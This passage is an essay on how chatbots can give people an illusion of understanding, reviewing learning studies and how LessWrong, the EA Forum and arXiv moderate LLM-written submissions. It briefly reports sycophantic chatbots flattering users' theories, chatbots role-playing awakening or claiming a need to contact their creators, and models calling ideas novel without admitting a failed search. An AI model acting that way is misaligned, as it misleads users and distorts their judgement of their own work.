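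It's also unclear how much of the drop corrects an illusion. Körner and colleagues had five trained judges score the explanations on the same scale. In the second study, the judges' scores were slightly higher than the participants' own first ratings, so by that standard the participants hadn't overrated themselves, and explaining made them too modest. In the first study, people did overrate their knowledge of devices, but only if they had just imagined themselves in a position of power, choosing a new flatmate.

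Trying to explain one thing can make people less sure they understand something else. In the first experiment in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one, and rated all six again. Across three experiments, attempting one explanation lowered people's ratings for things they hadn't explained. After struggling to explain how a zipper works, for example, they thought they knew less about how snow forms. People often give lower ratings the second time anyway, so the last two experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing.

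If the parent tries to explain the Attachment Layer and feels less confident afterwards, the feeling alone doesn't show that the Attachment Layer is flawed. The written explanation is more useful, because the parent can check it for a step that doesn't lead to the next one.

### Borrowed knowledge that feels like one's own

Looking something up can make people feel more knowledgeable than they are. "Searching for Explanations" (2015), by Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil, reports nine experiments on this. In the first, which had 202 participants according to The Psychologist, some people searched the internet for answers to questions such as how a zipper works, and others answered from memory. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things unrelated to those questions, in subjects such as the weather or American history. The people who had searched rated themselves higher.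 In later experiments, the effect appeared even when the searches didn't turn up an answer.

Searching for an explanation seems to increase people's confidence more than reading it alone does. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated this effect in four experiments, in which people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. The ease of searching may also matter. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, concluded from an experiment that people feel more confident in their own knowledge when a search engine makes answers easier to find.

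Adrian Ward's experiments, published in 2021, tested whether the added confidence was justified. The Psychologist reports that people who had taken a quiz with Google's help expected to do better on a second quiz without it than people who hadn't used Google, but they did no better. Some people were less overconfident when Ward had them write down their own answers before searching. Answering first presumably reminded them of what they hadn't known.

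A chatbot makes looking things up even easier, since the user doesn't have to choose a link or compare pages that disagree. If ease causes the illusion, chatbots should make it worse, but experiments only partly support that.

### Experiments on learning with chatbots

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four chatbots:

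- a standard chatbot that gave a full answer straight away
- one that gave an answer and then asked users to explain it back in their own words
- one that raised counterarguments and plausible wrong answers
- one that held back the answer and guided users towards it with hints

Participants had six to eight minutes to learn an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a logic puzzle about coins and a balance scale. After each task they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question. A researcher graded the answers.

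Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but their answers earned only 1.90 points out of 3. People who explained the concept back rated themselves lower, at 4.32, and earned 2.36 points. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the standard group rated itself 91 and earned 63, while the group that explained back rated itself 83 and earned 79. Self-ratings and grades measure different things, so these gaps are only a rough guide. The standard group also had the lowest average grade on the puzzle, 1.40 out of 4. The group that received hints had the largest lead over the standard group on the puzzle, at 1.14 standard deviations.

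Only the result for hints is statistically solid. The differences in grades for the concept could be due to chance. The statistics that Eleftheriou and colleagues list for self-rated understanding mostly repeat those for the grades, so it isn't clear whether the ratings of 4.65 and 4.32 really differ. They also once contrast the 4.65 with the grade of 1.40, although the rating is for the concept and the grade is for the puzzle.

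The four chatbots differed in other ways too. The standard one wrote long answers, while the others usually kept to a paragraph or two and offered quizzes and summaries. Each group had about 21 people, many recruited through the researchers' own networks. So the experiment makes it plausible that a standard chatbot leaves people confident and poorly informed, but doesn't establish it.

A much larger experiment gives firmer evidence. In "Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning" (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practise mathematics with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave hints their teachers had helped to design, or without AI. The standard chatbot improved practice scores by 48 percent, but when its users later took an exam without it, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had practised without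 AI. The version with hints improved practice scores by 127 percent, and its users did about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI.

Students who had used the standard chatbot didn't think they had learned less. The hints prevented the harm to learning, but students who had received them thought, wrongly, that they had done better in the exam than the students without AI.

"Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search on Depth of Learning" (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. People learned about an everyday subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either an LLM's summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had read the LLM's summary wrote shorter, less original advice with fewer facts. Readers who didn't know how the writers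 had learned about the subject were less inclined to follow that advice. The difference remained when the researchers gave both groups the same core facts.

However, the people who learned from an LLM also said they had learned less. They seem to have noticed that their knowledge was shallow, which is the opposite of an illusion of understanding. They may have judged their learning by their effort, since reading one summary takes less work than going through several web pages. The results may also reflect effort as much as knowledge, because Melumad and Yun judged learning mainly by the advice people wrote. The results are good evidence that people who read a summary have less to say afterwards, but they don't show that a summary makes people overconfident.

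### Why obscure language impresses people

The material in these experiments at least made sense, but the parent's conversation was full of phrases like "moral resonance" that had no settled meaning. People can be impressed by such phrases too.

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested an extreme case in "On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit" (2015). They used websites that randomly combine impressive words into grammatical sentences, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." In the first study, about 280 Canadian students rated ten such sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and 27 percent of the students gave an average of 3 or more. Students who did better on reasoning tests tended to give lower ratings.

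In a 2016 reply, Craig Dalton objected that readers may find real meaning in a sentence that nobody meant anything by, as they might in an obscure poem. Pennycook and colleagues answered that the sentence is still bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Both points apply to the parent, who may well have a good thought while reading about "developmentally scaffolded value learning". But the thought would be the parent's own, and another reader who sees only the phrase may never have it.

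Equations can impress people in a similar way. For "The Nonsense Math Effect" (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of the research in two real abstracts. He had added a sentence to one abstract, with an equation that made no sense in that context. Among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, 62 percent gave the higher rating to the abstract with the equation. Among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, 46 percent did, close to an even split. The second group presumably felt able to question the equation. FVT's equation would probably also be most impressive to readers who don't feel able to question it.

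Eriksson's was a single small study, with fewer than a hundred people in each of these two groups, and similar findings haven't always held up. A well-known 2008 paper reported that pictures of brain scans made articles about the mind more convincing. Robert Michael and colleagues tried to repeat this with nearly 2,000 people in "On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image" (2013) and found little or no effect. In experiments that Daniel Oppenheimer published in 2006, replacing simple words in a text with needlessly long ones even made readers think the author was less intelligent.

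Oppenheimer's explanation was that people dislike text that is hard to read. This may be one reason why a chatbot's jargon is more convincing than a student's. The chatbot puts unfamiliar terms into smooth, well-organised sentences, so a reader can get through a page on the Attachment Layer easily and may mistake that ease for understanding. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber offered a broader explanation in "The Guru Effect" (2010). He observed that readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". He argues that anyone who speaks or writes implies that the audience's effort will be worthwhile, and that readers reasonably put in more effort for an author they trust. If these readers still can't find a clear meaning, they will conclude that the text is too deep for them rather than empty. They may also work out an interesting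 interpretation of their own and credit the author with it. Other people then see this admiration, take it as evidence of the author's depth, and read the next obscure passage even more charitably.

Sperber did not test his argument experimentally, but Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues later tested the part about trust. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless passages attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. In their 2022 paper on what they called the Einstein effect, 76 percent of participants rated the scientist's nonsense at or above the midpoint of a credibility scale, and 55 percent, still a majority, did so for the guru's.

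The parent has good reason to trust a chatbot that has been right about tax forms and recipes. When its account of moral resonance is hard to follow, they may reasonably suspect that the fault is theirs. Sperber's gurus need other admirers to build their reputation, but a sycophantic chatbot can supply both the obscure text and the admiration.

Trust in experts also affects how people choose a teacher, and it may mislead them from an early age. In *Jargon Jinx*, McCarthy and Keil report three studies in which people judged explanations of how to repair an unfamiliar machine. A good teacher has to know the subject and make it understandable, but children failed to combine these two criteria when they judged who would teach well.

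### Who learns from a chatbot

Some people do learn from talking to a chatbot. Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, analysed 397 conversations about political issues between a chatbot and 152 people in the United States and India. The chatbot worked from a set of news articles, and they had told it to act as a tutor who asks questions instead of giving answers. Participants answered questions about the issue and rated their confidence before and after the conversation.

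People who often used words such as "realize" and "understand", which the researchers took as a sign of reflection, learned more in longer conversations. So did people who already felt capable of understanding politics. For everyone else, the length of the conversation made no clear difference to how much they learned.

When more of the chatbot's writing was explanation, people's confidence rose more, but their knowledge did not. Furniturewala and colleagues argue that explanations help people learn by getting them more engaged, but the effect they report through engagement is negative, so more explanation went with less learning by that route. They didn't experimentally vary the explanations or the length of the conversations, so people who were already learning may have kept talking. Counting words like "realize" is also a crude way to measure reflection. Even so, the study is a reason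 not to assume that long conversations with chatbots are useless, especially when the chatbot asks questions and the user thinks about them.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a stricter test of understanding, similar to the boat race one. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a slightly different question. For example, someone who knew its answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might have to predict its answer to the same question about a sports car. Participants made predictions both with and without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

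The 28 participants in Hong and Roth's study predicted 61.4 percent of the answers correctly without an explanation and 63.4 percent with one. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped, but with 700 questions in each condition, the improvement is 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. The participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 when they had an explanation. Sometimes a participant dropped a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the new question.

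Some explanations did help, when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. AI models making the same kind of predictions improved by about 15 to 30 percentage points on average with explanations. The models could also decline to guess, so part of that gain may come from guessing more often. The explanations may have contained useful information that people failed to use. But for the human participants, the study is stronger evidence for an illusion of understanding than against one.

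### Answering before reading

The evidence is strongest for learning with a chatbot that gives hints, which did better than a standard chatbot in both the small experiment and the large one. In the small experiment, most people in the hints group never pressed the buttons for an extra hint or the full solution, so they seem to have benefited mainly from having to take the next step themselves. Users can ask an ordinary chatbot to work this way, but they can also change their minds and ask for the answer. Hints don't reliably correct overconfidence, as the Turkish students' view of their exam results shows.

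Explaining looks more promising as a way to make people's confidence accurate. People who explained the answer back to the chatbot had the closest match between their self-ratings and their grades, though the difference may be due to chance. They had also just read the answer and could scroll up to check it, as one participant admitted doing. An explanation written before opening the chat, or with the chat closed, should be a harder test because there is nothing to copy. The zipper experiments used that kind of explanation and suggest it will lower people's confidence, sometimes too much.

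Trying to answer a question first can also help people learn, even if they get it wrong. In "The Pretesting Effect" (2009), Lindsey Richland, Nate Kornell and Liche Kao had students try to answer questions about a text before reading it. The students got most of the questions wrong, but on a later test they remembered the answers better than students who had spent the extra time reading. Together, this result and Ward's finding about writing down an answer before searching are a good reason to predict the answer before asking a chatbot.

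Someone who reads the explanation of the six-minute boat race first will probably find it obvious that the agent circles for three minutes, and may never learn that they would have got it wrong. If they instead write down "it will race straight to the finish" before asking a chatbot, they will discover a definite mistake and can work out which part of their reasoning led to it.

These methods work best when there is a right answer to compare with. The students who explained a concept back were learning something with an established meaning, so the chatbot could correct them. If the parent explains the Attachment Layer to the chatbot that invented it, the chatbot can only compare the explanation with its own earlier text, and it may approve of almost anything. The parent can still close the chat and write down what a programmer would have to do to build the layer. If they can write nothing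 more specific than "establish relational trust", they have found a gap that rereading the conversation would not have shown them.

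## What alignment forums have received since 2025 and how they responded

Someone who never tries to explain a theory without the chatbot may post it where researchers will read it. Since 2025 many people have done this on LessWrong, where moderators read a new user's first post before publishing it. The moderators have described these posts in some detail, and have written and later revised rules for them.

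### Counting the submissions

In mid-2025 a LessWrong moderator wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were presenting themselves as case studies of people who had discovered an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to an LLM. Their writing generally looked AI-generated, and their evidence was usually a conversation in which they had prompted a chatbot to play an AI that was becoming aware.

A colleague's table suggested a lower figure, about eight a day in the previous month, up from an average of less than one. This puzzled the first moderator, because about 30 new users were waiting for review each morning and the team seemed to reject more than half of them, perhaps more than three quarters, for poor chatbot-written text. That would be at least 15 a day, so the original estimate may have mixed up the awakening stories with other chatbot-written posts. The moderators also disliked the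 job and sometimes put it off, which left two days' posts to read at once. The table also left out 80 comments from that month, which bring the total to nearly 11 a day.

Eight months later, the same moderator remembered the estimate as 15 to 20. The table is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Both figures still represent a large increase.

The posts LessWrong receives reveal much less about the public. One reader suspected that chatbots were sending people there, and spent 20 minutes asking several, including Grok, ChatGPT and Claude, where to post such a discovery. Every answer included LessWrong. The check was quick, and the reader had previously mentioned LessWrong on at least one of the accounts, but other accounts gave the same result. The finding slightly reassured another commenter, who had been alarmed that a single site was getting so many of these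 posts.

Eight posts a day is about 240 a month. If chatbots had spread their recommendations evenly over a hundred forums, LessWrong would have received two or three a month from the same number of people. The increase could therefore mean that more people were having these conversations, that chatbots had started recommending the site more often, or both. People who became just as convinced but never posted don't appear in the count.

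The team commissioned a guide for these users that explained why a chatbot might claim to have woken up. One reader, who had believed that they had devised a brilliant theory and would win human rights for machines, thanked the guide's author for saving their life.

### From awakening stories to experiments

By early 2026 the same moderator was seeing far fewer awakening stories. More of the new users said that they and a chatbot had been running machine-learning experiments for months, and described them in terms from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. They wrote about ablation (switching off part of a model to see what changes) or the residual stream (the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to). Many said that they weren't experts and had a degree in something else, but that they had made a reasonable effort to check their work.

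The moderator found that these posts sounded plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting or how it related to anything people on the site were discussing. This is one person's impression, unsupported by a count, but it fits the fact that many chatbots could by then write and run programs. Automatic filters may also have removed some of the awakening stories before a moderator saw them.

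The new posts are harder to judge because the experiment may be real. Suppose a post reports that switching off one small part of a model makes it use 12 percent fewer moral words. A moderator would need to know whether switching off any other part of the same size has the same effect, how many parts the author tried before choosing this one, and whether somebody published the result years ago. Even a sound result may not matter, because a model can use fewer moral words and otherwise behave exactly as before. Awakening stories don't require these checks, and a moderator who has read a hundred of them can recognise the next one from its first paragraph. If a story takes two minutes to judge and an experiment takes half an hour, eight stories a day take 16 minutes and eight experiments take four hours.

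The team disagreed about whether a couple of the experiments were legitimate. This is hard to judge because LessWrong also publishes modest work by people training to be alignment researchers, who use AI heavily too. One commenter argued that chatbot-written posts would soon meet the standard the site sets for students, and that students learn from comments while people who submit such posts don't. The second claim seems too hasty, because an outsider who has run an experiment may learn as much from a good comment as a student would, provided they understand their experiment well enough to follow the comment.

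Another kind of post appeared later in 2026. Twice in one week, new users wrote that Claude had told them it needed to talk to its creators, and asked for help posting its message. The moderator took this for role play, but felt worse about turning these people away because they seemed to believe they were in a science-fiction story and were trying to do the right thing. The moderator also thought it possible that some future model would try to reach its developers.

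### What LessWrong's rules allow

The moderators adopted *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* in March 2025. People could use an LLM as an assistant if they added significant value to its output and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant". Unedited output could go into labelled sections that were collapsed by default. A later note barred first-time writers from including any AI text.

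A moderator can see a post's style but not whether the writer understands it, which is the right thing to ask. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, from 2026, the moderators admitted that the rule about style had become a de facto ban on LLM text. They had enforced it fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones.

The 2026 rules let authors publish LLM text in marked blocks that name the model. Whether text must go into a block depends on how the author produced it.

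| How the text came about | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| An LLM wrote it, whether or not a person then revised it | marked block |
| A person wrote it and an LLM substantially rewrote it | marked block |
| A person wrote it and an LLM lightly edited it | ordinary text |
| A person wrote it, using facts or arguments they found with an LLM's help | ordinary text |
| A person wrote it in another language and an LLM translated it word for word | ordinary text |
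| Computer code | ordinary text |

A detector scores the text outside the blocks, and the site automatically rejects a post that scores above a threshold. The moderators extended automatic rejection to established members and said they would lower the threshold. The blocks don't help newcomers much, because a first post that is mostly LLM text will probably be rejected anyway.

Under these rules, the parent with the theory about families could ask a chatbot to find research on how children learn right from wrong, then write about it without its help. But the policy says that a person who "borrows language" from an LLM hasn't written the text themselves. Several members objected that anyone who talks to chatbots picks up words from them. The moderators replied that they meant whole phrases, not single terms. So the parent could probably keep a word like "attachment", but would have to put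 "relational, developmentally scaffolded value learning" in a block.

### Whose words they are

The moderators took much of their reasoning from the four-step argument in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the LessWrong user TsviBT.

1. Readers care about the thinking that produced a text, and not only about the words.
2. As of 2025, an LLM's text has no such thinking behind it.
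3. So it can't do what a person's text does in communication.
4. So people shouldn't share it as if someone had written it.

TsviBT argued that it matters who published a text, even if the words would be identical coming from someone else, because readers also want to deal with that person. They ask follow-up questions, look for contradictions with what the person said last month, and remember who turned out to be right. If someone asked the parent why the Attachment Layer has to come first, the parent would have to ask the chatbot.

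The second step is the easiest to dispute, and the moderators didn't rely on it. They thought it was enough that somebody or something other than the poster had produced the text. They compared this to plagiarism, which steals credit and also misleads readers about what the plagiarist believes. When asked about a confident sentence, a poster may have to admit that they didn't write it and aren't that confident. One moderator pointed out that LessWrong posts often mention the author's own experience, such as being surprised by a result, and that an LLM can add a sentence like that when nobody was surprised.

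Another moderator cared less about false statements of that kind. In their view, someone who posts a text also implies that each statement in it is worth a reader's attention, and this isn't so for an LLM's text even when all of it is true.

The argument is weaker for texts that readers can check. One reader gave the example of a future model that writes a proof, has a computer verify it, and explains it in English. Hardly anyone would care what the model had been thinking. But few alignment posts include anything so easy to verify, so readers have to take part of most posts on trust.

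TsviBT also argued that nobody has a good reason to publish LLM text. If it contains surprising claims that the poster hasn't investigated, they shouldn't post it. If they have investigated the claims, they can write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is no point in posting it. The second step is doubtful, because a person can investigate a claim thoroughly and still write badly, especially in their third language. TsviBT would rather read the bad version, because a clumsy attempt to say something true still shows how its author thinks. A patient reader may agree, but moderators who review 30 new users each morning don't always have time to read that way.

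### Labels, bans and caps elsewhere

The Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good and often write about AI safety, chose to label AI-written posts. It first asked authors to disclose their use of LLMs at the top of a post. Some disclosed help that didn't need disclosing, while others claimed to have heavily edited LLM text they had barely changed. On 3 July 2026 the Forum replaced these notes with automatic labels. A commercial detector called Pangram scores each post, and the site marks it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unmarked. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text would go unlabelled. Authors can see the label before they publish and can dispute it.

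The Forum's moderators wanted something between a ban, which would hurt authors who find LLMs useful, and relying on readers' votes alone. Votes weren't enough because readers could put effort into a promising post before finding that it held only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. Readers can no longer assume, as they normally could, that a long post took longer to write than to read and that its author therefore thought it worth the effort.

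The labels didn't satisfy everyone. One daily reader complained that new posts by unknown users wore them out before they got past the titles. This reader wanted machine-written posts deleted so that they could give real newcomers a chance. Someone who had been a member for more than six years and worked over 60 hours a week replied that they could either develop an idea with a chatbot or not write at all, and that the complaint made them feel alienated. The head of the team that runs the Forum was unsure that any blanket rule would work. Two authors had recently dictated their detailed thoughts on technology for animal welfare to an LLM, and the head of the team thought the post it produced was very good.

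r/accelerate, a Reddit community that welcomes rapid progress in AI, chose bans. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that by mid-2025 its moderators had quietly removed more than 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. One moderator blamed LLMs, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for flattery). The announcement also called these users "schizoposters", an insult that treats strangers' posts as grounds for a diagnosis. But its moderators can hardly have acted out of hostility to AI, which makes it harder to put the complaints on LessWrong down to prejudice.

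Research archives have faced a similar problem. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, where many AI researchers post papers before journals review them, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, along with almost 9,000 support tickets in the later month. Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two new papers a month as a stopgap. The limit can't lead to false accusations, because nobody has to guess who wrote a paper, but it also holds back authors who have three good papers. SocArXiv, a smaller archive for the social sciences, went further. It stopped accepting papers about AI models and theories of AI's future for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026).

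### Objections and the moderators' replies

Many LessWrong members thought the site was filtering for style when it should be filtering for content. Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, often dictates a rough draft, has Gemini turn it into prose using samples of his earlier writing, and then edits the result. He worked out that the new rules would have required him to label several of his most widely read posts as LLM text, and said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. The moderators told him that dictation with light editing was fine, and that the four posts he had linked wouldn't have triggered the detector, which had scored them at 0.0.

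Another member concluded that moderators were really judging posts by the detector and their own sense of what a machine sounds like. That seems largely correct. Nanda then proposed letting authors declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it. A moderator replied that people were surprisingly bad at judging whether this was true, and that established members also got it wrong too often.

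Two members approved text that Claude had edited, then changed their minds when they reread it. One had argued that a filter for AI text measures the wrong thing. They had Claude Opus 4.6 condense the argument and said it had done the job in about a tenth of the time. A moderator found the new version empty. The details that made the original worth discussing were gone, and what remained was a call for a signal of quality, which everyone already wanted. The member reread it and agreed. The other member had dictated two thirds of a long series of posts, had Claude clean up the transcripts, and told the moderators that the result was no worse than their usual writing. They later found the posts "basically useless" to anyone who didn't already know the subject and rewrote nearly every sentence, though they mostly blamed their own dictation. Two anecdotes don't establish a rule, but these fit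 the evidence that people mistake easy-to-read text for text they understand.

Detectors also make mistakes. A newcomer ran three of their own papers, all written without AI, through commercial detectors, which rated them 55, 60 and 70 percent likely to be machine-written. The newcomer then wrote an open letter to the moderators, saying that companies claim error rates below 1 percent, while independent studies often find much higher rates, some above 10 percent. Suppose a site receives 500 human-written posts and 240 machine-written ones in a month, and its detector catches 90 percent of the machine-written ones, or 216. If the detector also wrongly flags 1 percent of the human-written posts, the site rejects five of them, about one in every 44 rejections. At 10 percent, it rejects 50, almost one rejection in five.

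LessWrong's standard notice is headed "Not obviously not Language Model", which puts the burden of proof on the author. Authors can message the moderators to convince them that a real person wrote the post, though the moderators may still refuse it. One writer who said they had used no LLM asked which style to avoid, because they rarely used LLMs at work and weren't sure. A mistaken label on the EA Forum does less damage than a mistaken rejection, since people can still read the post.

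People who write in a second language have more reason than most to use an LLM. The moderators advise them to write the whole post in their own language and ask for a word-for-word translation, which usually gets past the detector. This is reasonable advice for someone who thinks and drafts in Portuguese, but it is less helpful to someone who drafts in imperfect English and wants smoother sentences, because the policy allows only light editing. The EA Forum would let that person post the smoother version, perhaps with a label.

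One objection concerned research done largely by AI. A member asked why anyone would spend months guiding an agent through alignment research if the write-up had to carry the same mark as careless text, and expected such work to move elsewhere. A moderator pointed out that the rules restrict only unmarked LLM text, not research done by LLMs, which LessWrong already publishes. The moderator also didn't believe that models at the time could do alignment research on their own, and thought that once they could, AI companies would probably be the first to use them for it.

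The objector counted about 12 posts in six months that moderators had rejected by hand for LLM writing. The site had published 507 posts in February alone, so the objector thought it could accept more LLM posts. But the count left out automatic rejections, which the objector acknowledged were the vast majority. The underlying disagreement was about how often a largely automated post is worth reading. The moderator's low estimate dates from early 2026, and the answer will change as models improve.

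The remaining worry is that a site that rejects most outsiders will sooner or later reject a good idea. One user described on the EA Forum how LessWrong had turned down their essay, which proposed a way to measure alignment. They added detail after being told it was too simple, then cut it back after being told it was too complicated. One moderator finally replied that they had a personal policy of not reading such a post closely enough to decide, and didn't expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The user emailed the team, got no reply, tried an open discussion thread and was eventually banned. The account doesn't mention a chatbot and probably predates the surge, so LLMs didn't create this problem, though they must have made it worse.

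The user thought LessWrong had become an echo chamber, but wrote that they could be wrong, or even delusional, and that anyone who explained why would be doing them a favour. A reader on the EA Forum then said the essay was scattered and very hard to follow. The user thanked the reader, agreed that it needed reordering, and said they would gladly have made such changes if they had heard this sooner. The reader had only skimmed the essay, so the comment probably took a few minutes. LessWrong tells authors in its notices that its team lacks the time to review every essay on AI thoroughly, and a few minutes for each of 30 new users would take up much of a morning.

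Another outsider had used a chatbot to organise a theory that combined several fields. They felt "crushed and humiliated" when they read a warning that described their situation almost point by point. They had written to experts and heard nothing, and did not want to publish the theory openly in case it was good. They eventually decided to prepare it for a journal, because its reviewers would have to read it.

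## Questions that show whether a claim has substance

A journal's reviewers will probably ask that outsider how the theory works, what it predicts and who has already proposed something like it. Anyone can ask these questions without waiting for a journal. The list below starts with the quickest questions, which take a few minutes to answer, and ends with two that may take a day of reading.

1. Can someone restate the claim without its special terms?
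2. How does it work, step by step?
3. What follows if one condition changes?
4. What result would show the claim false, and has the author looked for it?
5. What is the nearest existing idea, and where does it fall short?
6. What does the claim predict that the nearest existing idea does not?

Research funders use similar lists. *The Heilmeier Catechism* sets out eight questions that DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, asks about every programme it considers. Applicants first explain, with "absolutely no jargon", what they are trying to do, then describe how people do it today and what is new in their approach.

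A false claim can have good answers to all six questions. The answers only show that it is definite enough for someone to check.

### Saying it in other words

In the party game Taboo, a player has to get a partner to say a word without using that word or five related ones. In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Yudkowsky turned the game into a method for clearing up arguments. For "baseball", a player could describe hitting a thrown ball with a long piece of wood and running between four safe positions. "It's what the Yankees play" is shorter, but it only helps someone who already knows baseball. A useful restatement of a claim is like the longer description, because someone who doesn't know the term can learn from it.

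Yudkowsky's rules are to avoid the word and its short synonyms, not invent a new word, and describe what an observer would see and what happens inside. LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* compares this to "unpacking" in philosophy, where replacing a term with a synonym is also forbidden.

In his example, Albert thinks a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry thinks it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert says that the tree makes the air vibrate and Barry says that nobody hears it, so they have nothing to argue about. A shared word can also hide a real disagreement. Two people may agree that a chatbot is "aligned" when one means that it follows the instructions of the company running it and the other means that it won't help anyone cause harm. If the company tells the chatbot to hide a dangerous fault from customers, the first person will expect it to comply and the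 second will expect it to refuse.

Removing the special term from a claim sometimes leaves nothing. In *P v NP Papers Galore* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the many claimed solutions he receives to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. One commenter announced 12 papers and a proof verified in Coq, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. Another reader opened the file and found that the theorem named "P_not_equal_NP" stated only "True", which Coq accepts immediately. The proof's author replied that the complete version was stored elsewhere, so the file doesn't rule out a proof, but it proved nothing about P or NP.

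This question can be unfair to technical work. Yudkowsky would replace "wave" with the wave equation if necessary, and a reader who can't follow the equation may wrongly conclude that the term is empty. Failing to explain a word also doesn't prove that it means nothing. Red isn't an illusion, even though hardly anyone can explain what it looks like to a person who has never seen it.

### Working through the steps

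Someone can restate a claim without knowing how the thing it describes is supposed to happen. Writing down the steps makes a missing one easier to see.

A reader gave a good example in the comments on *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a 2025 post by the LessWrong user eggsyntax. The reader once believed they had solved P versus NP with a fast method for SAT, the problem of whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Their method used a clever trick to convert a SAT problem into an easy problem, solved the easy problem, and converted its solution back into one for SAT. They were impressed by how easy the second step was, but later realised that the third was as hard as the original problem.

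For each step, it helps to ask whether another person could carry it out or check that it happened. An observation can still be valuable when its mechanism is unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before researchers found out how it relieves pain. An author who has found a reliable effect but can't explain it can still report it, and should say that the explanation is missing.

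Once the steps are written down, changing a condition and working out what follows takes only a minute or two, as with the time limit in the boat race. You can also use a version of this question to test arguments. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested checking whether a proof would also establish something false. For example, computers can quickly solve 2SAT, a version of SAT in which each condition involves two variables. If a supposed proof that the three-variable version is hard would work just as well for 2SAT, it must contain a mistake.

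One commenter raised this objection when reviewing such a proof. The author answered that a key step didn't apply to 2SAT, because a fast method for 2SAT exists. But the objection already relied on that fact. The author needed to show what in the reasoning depended on having three variables, and only repeated that the conclusion was false for two.

Experts often can't predict the effect of a change either, because real systems depend on many conditions. "I don't know, because it depends on how much training data there is" is still a much better answer than a new term, because a person could vary the amount of training data.

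### Looking for the result that would hurt

In a few minutes, an author can usually name a result that would show the claim is false, but looking for that result may take months. It matters whether they have looked, because people tend to test a favourite idea where it is likely to succeed. Some people write to Fortnow with a supposedly fast method for a hard problem like SAT that works on a small example. He would usually ask them to solve problems from SAT competitions, crack a code-breaking challenge or mine some bitcoin, all of which a fast general method would make possible.

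Tests on small examples can't distinguish a fast method from a slow one. A formula with 20 variables has about a million combinations of true and false, and an ordinary computer can try them all in about a second. With 100 variables, a computer that tried a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years. An author who has tested only formulas with 20 variables hasn't tested the sizes at which the method is likely to fail.

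A single bad result may have another cause, such as a bug in the code, and an author can reasonably check for one. They should check a good result just as carefully, because an author who looks for bugs only after bad results will miss the ones that make results look better.

### Finding the nearest existing idea

Most new ideas resemble older ones, and an author who doesn't know the older ones can't say what theirs adds. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim described a case in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). His colleague Steve Hsu had announced a published physics paper whose main idea came from GPT-5, and an OpenAI executive promoted it. Oppenheim objected that physicists had known the answer to the paper's question for 35 years, so even a correct answer would not have been new. He later added that he had found a more serious problem.

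An LLM can help with the search, but the wording of the request matters. One reader of eggsyntax's post advised asking "Is there prior art here?" instead of "Is this novel?", because models readily call an idea novel but tend not to report that a search found nothing. Authors also need to open the sources. Physics World's *In the age of AI we must double down on the skills* describes how medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented a disease called "bixonimania" and publicised it in blog posts and two preprints to test whether chatbots would spread it. Someone searching for related work could have found those preprints and thought the disease was real.

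A search can also miss closely related work that uses different words. For example, without the three layers, the parent's theory about families is that a system learns good behaviour from people who correct it, which is roughly how reinforcement learning from human feedback already works. To add something, the parent has to explain what families do that raters don't.

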